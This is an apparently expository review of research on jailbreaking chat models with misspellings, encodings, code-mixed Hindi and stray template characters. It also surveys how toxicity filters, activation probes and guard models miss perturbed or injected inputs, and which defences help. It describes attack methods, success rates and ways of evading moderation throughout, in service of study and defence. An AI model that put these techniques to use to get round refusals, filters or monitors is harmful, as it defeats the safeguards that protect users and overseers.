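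*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes this failure to a difference between two stages of training. A chat model learns to read during pre-training, by predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text that includes misspellings, slang and many languages. It learns to refuse later, during safety tuning, from far fewer and probably much tidier examples. Both abilities extend beyond the training examples, but the ability to read extends further, so some requests are close enough to the pre-training text for the model to understand but too far from the safety examples for it to refuse. The paper calls this mismatched generalisation and distinguishes it from competing objectives, where the training to be helpful conflicts with the training to refuse. Competing objectives seem a better explanation for persuasive requests than for misspelt ones.

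If mismatched generalisation is the right explanation, a model can become easier to attack as it gets better at reading. Wei and colleagues found an example using 32 harmful requests and a standard encoding that makes text unreadable to people. Without the encoding, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each complied with 3% of the requests. When both the request and the reply were encoded, GPT-4 complied with 34%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3% because it couldn't follow the encoded text, not because it was better at refusing. 91% of its replies were unclear.

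The same experiments give weaker support when the change affects only the request. GPT-4 complied with three of the 32 requests when they were encoded but the replies were not. Two other tests made simple changes to the letters, which are closer to misspellings. GPT-4 answered five requests in the first and three in the second, while Claude v1.3 answered two and none. GPT-4 answered one of the unaltered requests and Claude answered none, so these differences could be due to chance.

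Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the companies' training data, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes it as a "prominent hypothesis" and says the causes are not understood well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) calls the same problem overfitting, in which the model learns the patterns in its limited safety data too closely and misses unfamiliar ones.

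### Words spelt by ear

Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, tested the hypothesis with a style of writing common in text messages. People who use English alongside another language often spell words as they sound ("dezain" for "design") and write both languages in Latin letters. Aswal and Jaiswal suspect that this style is common in pre-training data and nearly absent from safety tuning.

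Aswal and Jaiswal wrote three versions of 460 harmful requests from 23 categories. The English version described a hypothetical scenario. The mixed version put part of the text into Hindi, and the misspelt version also changed the spelling of sensitive words, altering about 11% of the request. Four models answered each version at six temperatures. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models tested, to judge whether the replies were harmful and whether they addressed the original request. Its judgements agreed well with human readers' in the two settings the researchers checked.

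The table shows average results without a jailbreak template (prepared text meant to stop a model from refusing). The relevance columns exclude refusals.

| Model | Success, English | Success, mixed | Success, misspelt | Relevance, English | Relevance, mixed | Relevance, misspelt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 63% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
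| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 55% | 98% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 68% | 99% | 94% | 74% |

The results for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B fit the hypothesis well. Both models complied far more often with the misspelt version, and nearly all their replies that weren't refusals still addressed the original request. Mistral complied with most requests in plain English, so there were few refusals for misspellings to prevent. The final step lowered both success and relevance on Gemma, which suggests the model had trouble reading the text. Misspellings may weaken refusals mainly in models that can read them, but four models are too few to establish this.

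Mixing in Hindi accounted for half of the total increase on Llama and more than a third on GPT-4o-mini. The rest didn't always come from misspelling alone. Aswal and Jaiswal print two requests in all three versions, and in one of them the last step changed only the spelling. In the other, the last step also replaced ordinary English words such as "specific" and "purpose" with Hindi ones, and translated one of the sensitive words instead of misspelling it.

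We can't tell how much misspellings alone would affect compliance without testing them in otherwise plain English. The ordinary English typos in the earlier test raised compliance by only about one percentage point, but nobody had deliberately put them in sensitive words.

The hypothetical scenario probably helped too. Aswal and Jaiswal also tried an older attack that mixes many languages, and it succeeded 11 to 16 percentage points more often when the requests used the scenario. All three versions in the table include the scenario, so it can't explain the differences between them, but they might all succeed less often as direct questions.

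Jailbreak templates mostly cancelled the effect of the misspellings on GPT-4o-mini and Llama, the two models that had resisted the English requests best. With any of the four templates tested, the misspelt version succeeded at most 18% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 21% on Llama. Presumably these models had learned to refuse requests that looked like known jailbreaks. Gemma and Mistral complied at least 80% of the time with every template.

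Aswal and Jaiswal found a similar pattern when they asked for images. Averaged over five categories, success rose from 22% in English to 67% in the misspelt version on GPT-4o-mini, and from 43% to 67% on Nano Banana Pro, a newer Google model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, success fell from 32% to 26%, even though the model's own refusals fell from 34 to 23. A separate filter blocked 53 requests, up from 39.

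Most of the misspelt requests also got past OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged about 61% of the English requests but only 7.4% of the misspelt ones. Measuring how unusual the text was didn't help catch them, because harmless requests in the same style were just as unusual.

### Where does the refusal get lost?

Aswal and Jaiswal first studied Llama 3 8B with attribution, which estimates how much each input token contributes to a particular reply, in this case a refusal. The method moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up the gradients for each token. Sensitive words in an English request had high scores, which means they made the refusal more likely. In the misspelt version, the tokenizer split these words into fragments that had low scores.

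Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that the tokenizer is the root cause, but their analysis is weak evidence for this. They analysed only requests for which the misspelt version had worked much better than the mixed one. They also left out every token with a score between −0.2 and 0.2. If a word with a score of 0.5 splits into three fragments that score 0.17 each, all three disappear from the chart, though together they contribute about as much as the whole word did.

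Aswal and Jaiswal next trained probes on the model's layers. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each of which updates an internal vector for every token. Each probe learned to tell the harmful English requests from harmless ones in the same style, and was about 99% accurate. When they applied the same probes to misspelt requests, accuracy was about 50% at the input, no better than guessing. It rose to about 99% in layers 7 to 17 and fell back to about 50% from layer 24 onward.

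The results for the middle layers are good evidence that the model processed the misspelt requests much like the English ones. They don't prove that it recognised harm, because the harmless requests came from a general collection and the probes may simply have learned to tell the topics apart. The later fall is harder to interpret because later layers help choose the words of the reply, and a request that is partly in Hindi may change that choice. Aswal and Jaiswal didn't apply the probes to the mixed version without misspellings, which could have separated the two effects.

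Finally, they retrained layers 18 to 32 so that the model would respond to an altered request as it already did to the English one. They didn't label any replies as refusals. The training minimised

L = Σ p(t) ln[p(t) / q(t)],

where p(t) is the probability of the next token t after the English request, q(t) is its probability after the altered request, and the sum covers all tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer (the numbers are invented). The English request gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the altered request gives them 0.3 and 0.7, so L is 0.79. If training changes the second pair to 0.8 and 0.2, L falls to 0.04.

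Aswal and Jaiswal tested the result on 521 further requests that a program had converted to the misspelt style. Success fell from 46% to 19%, while relevance fell from 94% to 86%. They also trained the model to give both versions of a request similar internal vectors, without matching its outputs. This restored the accuracy of the probes, but success fell only to 40%, and relevance fell to 42%. Combining both kinds of training gave 22% success and 91% relevance.

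A probe can therefore detect a harmful request in a model that still fails to refuse it. The experiment also shows that developers can extend refusals to a new style of writing by training on it, as they could with the past tense. Aswal and Jaiswal say it confirms that the failure begins after layer 17. But they didn't retrain any other set of layers for comparison, and a different set might have worked just as well. They also didn't measure how often the retrained model refused harmless misspelt requests.

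### A direction for refusal

Researchers with a chat model's weights can find something like a score for "refuse" inside it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction in a model's internal vectors that controls whether it refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) calculates such a direction for each layer as

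r = (average of h over refused requests) − (average of h over answered requests),

where h is the internal vector for a request. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the average is (5, 5) for refused requests and (2, 1) for answered ones, r is (3, 4). The further a request's vector lies along this direction, the more it resembles the vectors of refused requests.

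To check that the direction r caused refusals, Arditi and colleagues removed the part of every internal vector along r. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then began to comply. Adding r made models refuse harmless requests.

A misspelling might therefore prevent a refusal by making the part of the vector along r too small to trigger one, while the rest of the vector still carries the request's meaning. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao et al. (2025), a different team from the one that tested multilingual typos, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

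Later work suggests that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 types of refusal. Directions for safety and content rules were more alike than those for requests that a model couldn't carry out or that lacked detail. Yet moving the internal vectors along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Wollschläger et al. (2025), cited in *Minionese*, found families of directions that could control refusal.

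### Using misspellings to find the components

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) used misspellings to find the neurons behind refusals. A neuron is a small unit inside a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. Liu and colleagues swapped neighbouring letters in the sensitive words of a request, which changed the tokens but left the words readable, and compared the neurons' activations before and after.

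Their measure of refusal was the gap between the average score of tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", and that of tokens that begin an agreeable reply, such as "Sure". A positive gap predicts a refusal. The sign of the gap correctly predicted the reply to 94% to 100% of harmful requests across three model families. The importance of a neuron n is

I(n) = c(n) × Δa(n),

where c(n) is how strongly its activation pushes the gap up or down, and Δa(n) is how much the misspelling changes that activation. If c is 0.5 and the activation falls from 4 to 1 (invented numbers), I is 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5, so the misspelling lowers the gap by about 1.5 through that neuron. A neuron whose activation changes a great deal but has no effect on the gap gets an importance of zero.

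Liu and colleagues selected the 50 most important of Qwen3-4B's 350,208 neurons. All 50 were in the last seven of the model's 36 layers. Switching them off reduced the gap by 64% on the 16 harmful requests used to find them, and by 56.6% on 200 new ones. Switching off 50 random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect. In another test, they gave the model a misspelt request but set the 50 neurons to the activations they had for the correct spelling. The gap returned to slightly above its original value. Most of the misspelling's effect on how the reply began therefore seems to pass through very few neurons.

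These neurons mainly control how the model phrases a refusal. Switching off all 50 changed the form of about 80% of Qwen3-4B's replies to 520 harmful requests. In 57% of cases, a standard refusal became a warning that the act was illegal or unethical, and another 18% of the replies were hard to classify. Only three replies complied, all with disclaimers. A judge that searched for refusal phrases could have counted many of the warnings as successful attacks.

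Liu and colleagues also report that switching off the same neurons made the model comply with 12 of 14 requests it had previously refused. That seems to contradict the result for 520 requests. The smaller test used only the first 60 tokens of each reply, so it may have counted replies as compliant when they began without a refusal but never gave harmful help. The larger test is better evidence about what the model would provide.

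Other models don't have the same arrangement. Switching off the 50 most important neurons reduced the gap by 39% in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B but had no effect in Gemma 2 9B. Liu and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after its training as a chat model. The only clearly detectable weight changes were in attention, the part of a model that passes information between tokens, and not in the 50 neurons they had found. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training routes signals about harm through existing neurons. If so, a misspelling may keep the right signal from reaching those neurons, although the comparison doesn't test this.

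### Is the tokenizer to blame?

A misspelling changes both the text and its tokens, so a failure to refuse could come from either change. Retokenization changes only the tokens. For example, a model that normally receives "probable" as one token might receive "prob" and "able" instead.

If fragmented words are enough to prevent a refusal, splitting a correctly spelt request into unusual tokens should sometimes prevent one too. Jain and colleagues cite apparent evidence of this from Geh et al. (2025), who found that unusual tokenizations could preserve a request's meaning and still bypass safety measures. Ordinary users can't choose the tokens, however, because the service's tokenizer always splits a given text the same way.

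Jain and colleagues' results suggest that changes in tokenization don't fully explain the effect of typos. They gave OLMo-2 7B many versions of each programming task, either adding typos or tokenizing the same text differently, and counted a task as solved if any attempt worked. For the same number of attempts, the model solved more tasks with typos than with retokenization, though it solved the most with ordinary random sampling. Jain and colleagues conclude that much of the variety typos produce comes from changing the text itself, since a typo can remove a familiar word or alter its meaning.

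They also found that the model's failures on normal and unusual tokenizations decreased together during training, and dropped markedly when it learned to follow instructions. Its ability to handle strange tokens seemed to be part of its general competence. But those tests covered code and mathematics. A model could learn to solve a programming task written in fragmented words and still fail to apply its safety training to requests written that way.

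The tokenizer probably contributes to some failures, but Aswal and Jaiswal go too far in calling it the root cause. A fairer test would compare three versions of each English request: the original, the same text split into unusual tokens, and a misspelt version that splits into about as many tokens. If only the misspelling changed refusals, the altered text would have to be the cause. If both changes had the same effect, the tokenizer would be the better explanation.

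### One character after the user's message

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, found a failure to refuse that required no change to the request. Before a chat model receives a message, software puts it into a template that may include general instructions and labels for the user and the model. The last label marks where the model's reply begins. When an error in another experiment left one extra character after that label, the researchers noticed that the model began answering harmful requests.

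They tested the same change on eight open models with 100 harmful requests. The table shows how often the replies contained no refusal phrase. This method of judging was correct for 74 of 80 sampled replies.

| Model | Usual template | One added character |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
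| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

A user's typo can't cause this, because the template's last label comes after everything the user types. An engineer who edits the template can cause it, and so can anyone who runs an open model or tampers with its shared settings. A stray character in a service's template would affect every user's requests, including correctly spelt ones.

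Lin and colleagues trace the effect to pre-training. Tokenizers usually merge this character with neighbouring text, so it seldom appears on its own. When the team tokenized 10,000 web texts, the token that most often followed the character was a number. None of the models normally began a reply with a number, but many did after the added character, apparently starting a list instead of a refusal. A pattern from pre-training overrode the safety tuning, even though the request looked ordinary.

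The tokenizer can't be the only cause, because Vicuna and Llama 2 use the same one. Llama 2 normally begins every reply with this character, so adding it to the template didn't disrupt the reply. Lin and colleagues further trained two copies of Vicuna on 1,000 ordinary instructions, with the character at the start of the examples for only one of them. The attack then succeeded 23% of the time on that copy and 99% on the other. The copy trained with the character was still vulnerable to other punctuation marks.

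In the version published in 2025, Lin and colleagues add that Claude and GPT-3.5 behaved the same way. They had explained in the 2024 version that closed models were hard to test thoroughly because outsiders can't edit their templates. The evidence is therefore strongest for the open models in the table.

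## Do the filters around a chat model share the old classifiers' weakness?

Many companies that run chat models supplement the models' refusals with a filter, a separate classifier that checks the user's message before the model answers it or the reply before the user sees it. Some also use probes, like those in the previous section, to classify a message using the model's internal activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses probes to detect misuse in the public versions of its Gemini model.

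A filter or probe typically scores each text and compares the score with a threshold to produce a label such as "harmful" or "harmless". The attacker's problem from the first section applies unchanged, with no judge needed to turn a reply into a label, so the older research should carry over to filters more directly than to refusals. An attacker using a chat service usually sees only whether a message got through, which is the difficult label-only setting. But some filters, such as Llama Guard, are open models, so an attacker can download a copy and see its scores.

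### Perspective in 2017

Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, scores the toxicity of online comments from 0% to 100%. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine phrases from the service's website that had scored 79% to 91%. They altered the offensive words by hand, doubling or swapping letters or putting dots or spaces between them, and the scores fell to between 2% and 20%. For example, swapping two letters in "stupid" lowered the score of "It's stupid and wrong" from 89% to 17%.

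An edit that worked on a word in one phrase usually worked on the same word in other phrases, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of misspellings and stop querying the service. Random changes to the offensive words were less effective, as in the studies of other classifiers.

Perspective also made the opposite mistake, giving high toxicity scores to harmless text. When Hosseini and colleagues negated the same nine phrases, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%, and "It's not stupid and wrong" got 83%. Both kinds of error suggest that the score depended mostly on whether the text contained a recognisable insult. But nine chosen phrases can't show how often such errors occurred in real comments.

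Google has since updated the model. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) claims that the service had not improved significantly since 2017, but it focuses on negation, so it provides little evidence about misspellings.

### Three typing errors and a probe

The main experiment by David and colleagues, whose test of refusals appeared earlier, measured what ordinary typos do to a probe. They trained it on messages from 29 public collections, with 168,440 messages in all. About a third were malicious, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. The probe reads one vector h from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token of the user's message, and computes

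score = w · h + b,

where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A standard function converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

David and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages. At that threshold, it detected 97.4% of malicious ones. With an average of 3.3 character edits per message, mostly near the end, detection fell to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many malicious messages.

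Another common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Both results can be true because the AUC is based on all pairs of malicious and harmless messages, while detection at a 1% false-positive rate depends on the few harmless messages with the highest scores.

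Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe gives 100 malicious messages a score of 0.9. Of 100 harmless messages, one scores 0.7, one scores 0.6 and the rest score below 0.3. If the operator accepts one false alarm, they can set the threshold just above 0.6, and the probe catches every malicious message. If typos then lower twelve of the malicious scores to 0.5, the probe misses those twelve and detection falls to 88%. But each of the twelve still scores higher than 98 of the 100 harmless messages. Of the 10,000 pairs of one malicious and one harmless message, only 24 are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.9976. To catch the twelve, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.5 and accept two false alarms.

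The real probe behaved similarly. At a false-positive rate of 5%, typos lowered detection only from 99.5% to 96.7%. But at that rate, a service that receives a million messages a day, nearly all of them harmless, would flag about 50,000 harmless ones, compared with 10,000 at a rate of 1%. Operators therefore have good reason to choose the stricter threshold, where typos reduce detection the most.

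### Where the probe reads

Twelve points is a large loss for typos that nobody selected for their effect. Random misspellings barely affected the older classifiers, even in much larger numbers. The difference seems to come from where the probe reads the model's activations.

David and colleagues compared the internal vectors for messages with and without a single typo. At the misspelt token, the vector turned by 43° to 56° on average in all three models they tested, but its length barely changed. For comparison, the end-of-message vectors of two different prompts were 34.6° apart on average in Llama's last layer. These typos didn't change the number of tokens, so a misspelling can turn the vector substantially without splitting a word into more tokens.

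The effect faded quickly. About ten tokens after the typo, the rotation was less than 15% of its original size. If a vector of length R turns by an angle θ, its tip moves by

2R sin(θ/2).

With R = 10, a turn of 50° moves the vector by 8.5, and a turn of 7.5° moves it by only 1.3. This distance multiplied by the length of w is the most a linear probe's raw score, before conversion to the 0-to-1 scale, can change. The actual change is often much smaller, because movement at right angles to w has no effect on the score. Under the clustered typos, the median malicious message's score barely changed, but one in twenty of these messages lost 0.49 or more on the 0-to-1 scale.

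A typo early in a long message should therefore do little harm to a probe that reads the last token, but a typo in the last word may do a lot. David and colleagues also trained a small neural network, which is a more powerful classifier, to read the same token, and it lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe.

They then tested four probes that read several tokens. One averages the vectors of the last 16 tokens. The other three transform each token's vector, then combine the results by averaging them, giving more weight to relevant tokens (attention), or taking the highest values (maximum). The table gives the change in detection at a 1% false-positive rate. The spread-out errors are typos in every second word. The last column gives detection without typos on datasets not used in training.

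| Probe | Clustered errors | Spread-out errors | Detection on unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −12.0 points | −6.9 points | 38.9% |
| Average of last 16 tokens | −0.9 points | −4.5 points | 44.3% |
| All tokens, average | −0.3 points | −16.8 points | 40.6% |
| All tokens, attention | −0.5 points | −3.8 points | 46.3% |
| All tokens, maximum | −0.5 points | −3.9 points | 44.3% |

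Averaging dilutes a few bad vectors. If one of 16 vectors moves by 8, the average moves by 0.5, but if half of them move by 8 in the same direction, the average moves by 4. Attention and maximum probes can rely on tokens that still carry clear evidence, which probably explains why they did best on spread-out errors. But averaging alone can't explain the 16.8-point loss, because the probe that averages the last 16 tokens lost only 4.5 points.

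David and colleagues also tried to repair the last-token probe. Training it on messages with random typing errors raised detection of misspelt messages from 85.4% to 93.8%. A better fix was to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, read the probe at the end of that text, where the effect of the typos has mostly faded, and remove the text before the model replies. Detection was then 99.3% without typos and 98.7% with them. Processing the extra text took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

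### Unfamiliar data did more damage than typos

All these results come from probes tested on messages from the same 29 collections as their training data. David and colleagues also trained each probe on 28 collections and tested it on the one left out. The average AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe, and accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77.5% and 82.1%. On the seven collections that contain both malicious and harmless messages, the last-token probe detected an average of only 38.9% of the malicious ones at a 1% false-positive rate, even without added typos.

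The average combines very different results. The last-token probe detected 93.5% of the malicious messages in one collection and 0.5% in another. All five probes flagged at least 97% of a collection of harmless conversations about using software tools.

Typos lowered average detection on unseen data by a further 3.5 points, a drop that looks small mainly because detection was already low. In the two collections where the last-token probe still worked well, typos lowered its detection by 8.1 and 11.2 points. The added text had nearly removed the effect of typos on familiar data. On unseen data, it raised average detection to 47.2%, but typos then lowered that by 4.5 points, slightly more than without the added text.

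Fomin (2026, *When Benchmarks Lie*) introduced this test for detectors of malicious prompts and tried to explain the result. He trained probes on four language models, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 messages. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in an ordinary test and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across the four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Some of that gap may arise because Fomin pooled the scores of separately trained probes, and a score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. But accuracy also fell, from 99.5% to 79.4% on one dataset and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another.

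Fomin's explanation is that a probe can learn which dataset a message came from. Eleven of his datasets contain only malicious or only harmless messages, so a probe that recognises, say, the layout of a company's e-mails labels that whole dataset correctly without detecting intent. A separate classifier could identify a message's dataset from the model's activations with up to 96.6% accuracy.

He also split the activations into features, patterns that may correspond to recognisable concepts, and checked how far a classifier's use of each feature depended on a single dataset. For feature j, the measure is

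r(j) = the lowest value of w(j, without dataset i) / w(j),

where w(j) is the feature's weight after training on all the data, and i runs over the datasets. If a weight of 2.0 drops to 0.06 when one dataset is left out, r is 0.03. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if r is below 0.5. By that measure, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 on a larger Gemma model. Removing the 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, so they don't explain the gap by themselves. None of seven standard remedies closed it either.

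Both studies come from the security company Zenity and share an author, Fomin, so they don't independently confirm each other. Kramár and colleagues at Google also found that probes failed to generalise to some real-world conditions, particularly very long inputs.

### Typos and rewordings in front of recent guards

Many current filters, often called guard models, are themselves language models that classify text. Published word and character attacks have caused recent filters to miss more harmful text. In *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), for example, changing the shapes of Chinese characters raised language models' miss rate by 5.6 percentage points on hostile texts and 7.5 points on abusive ones. It also raised the rate of false alarms on harmless texts by 5.6 points.

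Ordinary rewording can change a guard model's label, but it rarely does so when the guard has confidently called a reply safe. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open guard models on paraphrases of chat models' replies. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, so it classified the second refusal as unsafe. Depending on the guard, 36% to 75% of the replies confidently called unsafe had at least one paraphrase that changed the label. For replies confidently called safe, the share was below 1% for every guard.

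The high figures probably rest on few replies, since three of the six are exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, which very small groups tend to produce. The guard may also have wrongly flagged some harmless replies, as with the refusal above, and in those cases a paraphrase that changed the label corrected a mistake. Training the guards to score all paraphrases of a reply alike reduced flips on average but increased some flip rates on unfamiliar styles.

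In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards more carefully. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, and these guards decide whether its next action is safe. They took 1,220 actions with known labels and changed only the user's original request. They added typos to 8% of the eligible words, reworded the request in five other ways, or translated it into one of five languages. To measure each guard's normal inconsistency, they also made a version that differed only in spacing.

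This control was essential because verdicts changed even when only the spaces did, for 12.7% of actions with the open model gpt-oss-120b and 1.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. Typos never raised a guard's rate of changed verdicts by more than 1.1 points above its baseline. Averaged over all six kinds of English rewording, no general-purpose model exceeded its baseline by more than 1.4 points. ShieldAgent, a small model trained to judge agents, exceeded its baseline by 3.5 points, and by 10.5 points when the request was in Swahili.

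The results suggest that a large general model is a steadier guard than a small specialised one, but they don't show that either would catch a misspelt attack. The harmful material in these tests was mostly in the agent's actions or the documents it had read, which the researchers didn't alter. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard, gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the user's request. They also didn't search for the most damaging rewording.

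*Calling the Bluff* (2026) did alter the text being classified. When half of the content words in Chinese dialogues were written in Latin letters, a detector of harmful dialogue lost only 0.2% of its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. The test used 500 dialogues, and the paper gives no margin of error. OpenAI's moderation service did far worse on the phonetic misspellings described in the previous section. This may be because the detector was more familiar with the style of writing it was tested on, since Latin spellings of Chinese are standardised and phonetic misspellings are not.

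### When the filter fails and the refusal holds

A filter and a chat model learn from different examples and make different decisions, so they don't necessarily fail on the same messages. In one of David and colleagues' examples, a few typos in a request for help with a phishing e-mail moved the probe's input vector by 31.6°, yet Llama replied with exactly the same refusal. A probe could miss such a message without harm to anyone. A filter can also block a request that the model would have answered.

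Filters also differ from one another. Fomin compared the probe on Llama 3.1 8B with two filters from Meta and with Llama itself, instructed to act as a judge. The probe was tested on datasets it had not been trained on. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides a malicious instruction in a document or e-mail that the model reads. An extraction attack tries to make the model reveal hidden information.

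| Kind of message | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama as judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreak | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Indirect injection | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Extraction | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
| Harmless message (false alarms) | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard caught nearly every plain harmful request but missed most jailbreaks, while Prompt Guard 2 caught every extraction attack but only about a third of harmful requests. The judge model detected between 11% and 93% of indirect injections depending on how its instructions were worded, and the wording that detected the most also flagged 18.9% of harmless messages.

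Using a filter and a refusal together helps most when they fail on different messages. The chance that a harmful request gets through both is

P(filter misses it) × P(model complies, given that the filter missed it).

Suppose the filter misses 14.6% of harmful requests and the model complies with 10% (the 10% is invented). If the failures are independent, about 1.5% of harmful requests get through. If the model complies only with requests that the filter also misses, 10% get through and the filter adds nothing.

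Changing the text can weaken the filter and the model at once. In the phonetic study, OpenAI's service missed about 39% of the English requests and GPT-4o-mini complied with 10%, so no more than 10% could have got past both. When the requests were misspelt, those rates rose to 92.6% and 50%. If both rates apply to the same requests, at least 42.6% would have got past both. Multiplying the two error rates measured on clean text would have badly underestimated the risk.

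False alarms add up too. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and the model refuses 3%, up to 4% of harmless messages get no answer.

A filter on the replies has an advantage over one on the requests, because a chat model that understands a misspelt request will often answer in normal spelling. The filter can then look for harmful content without deciphering the request. An attacker can try to get around this by asking for the reply in an altered form too, as in the experiments where GPT-4 both read and wrote encoded text, but the model then has to write a useful answer in that form.

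## Which defences carry over from classifiers to chat models?

Researchers have defended classifiers by cleaning the text before the classifier reads it, by training on attacked examples, by proving that no permitted change can flip the label, and by taking a vote over randomly altered copies of the text. Each approach has a counterpart for chat models, though the proofs guarantee much less there. These counterparts have worked best against meaningless strings added to a request, and much less well against reworded requests.

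### Cleaning the input

A single typo chosen by an attacker cut BERT's accuracy on film review sentences from 90.3% to 45.8%. To defend against this, Pruthi and colleagues put a word recogniser in front of the classifier. It describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, then predicts the intended word from this description and the surrounding words. "Supreb" and "superb" have the same description, so swapping inner letters has no effect. With the recogniser, BERT's accuracy after one edit of any kind was 75.0%, compared with 67.0% with an ordinary spelling checker. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell by two percentage points.

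The recogniser that made the fewest mistakes was not the best defence. When the basic version doesn't recognise a word, it can pass the word to a second recogniser trained on more text or replace it with "a". Using the second recogniser produced fewer wrong words (6.9% compared with 10.6%) but left BERT slightly less accurate under attack (73.0% compared with 75.0%). Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, the number of different outputs an attacker can produce divided by the number of edits tried. If 200 misspellings of a word lead to 60 different outputs (invented numbers), the sensitivity is 0.3. Replacing every unknown word with "a" lowers sensitivity because it gives the attacker fewer outputs to choose from.

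Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, built a defence around this idea. Their attacker may put one typo in every word, which allows 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable". They sort similarly spelt words into groups and give the classifier only a code for each word's group. "At" and "aunt" can both become "aut". If they share a group, that typo can't change the code, but the classifier can no longer tell the two words apart. Jones and colleagues chose the groups by looking for a high value of

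Φ = γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability.

Fidelity is high when common words don't share codes with each other, and stability is high when each common word's typos map to few different codes. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two.

For about two-thirds of film review sentences, every permitted typo led to the same sequence of codes, and most other sentences had only a few possible sequences. A program can therefore check every possible sequence and find the exact accuracy against all permitted typos. The table shows averages over six tasks.

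| System | No typos | Typos found by a search | Worst permitted typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | not computed |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | not computed |
| BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% | not computed |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The guarantee lowers accuracy on ordinary text by ten points and covers only the typos its definition includes. Charmer defeated the defence almost every time once the attack could use characters other than lowercase letters.

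*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of cleaning requests to chat models: having GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase them, and splitting their words into unusual tokens. (This is a different team from Jain, Day and Can, who studied retokenization in OLMo-2.) The attack added a string of 20 gradient-optimised tokens to an otherwise unchanged harmful request. The table shows how often small chat models of the time complied.

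| Model | Request alone | With added string | String, then paraphrased | String, then retokenized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca 7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | not given |
| Falcon 7B | 78% | 70% | not given | 78% |

Paraphrasing removed the string and returned Vicuna and Guanaco to roughly their usual rates of compliance. It helped little with Alpaca, which complied with nearly everything even without the string, and the small improvement came from GPT-3.5 Turbo declining to paraphrase some of the requests. Removing an attack only restores a model's behaviour on clean text. This is usually enough for a film-review classifier that labels clean reviews accurately, but a chat model will refuse a cleaned request only if it had already learned to refuse it.

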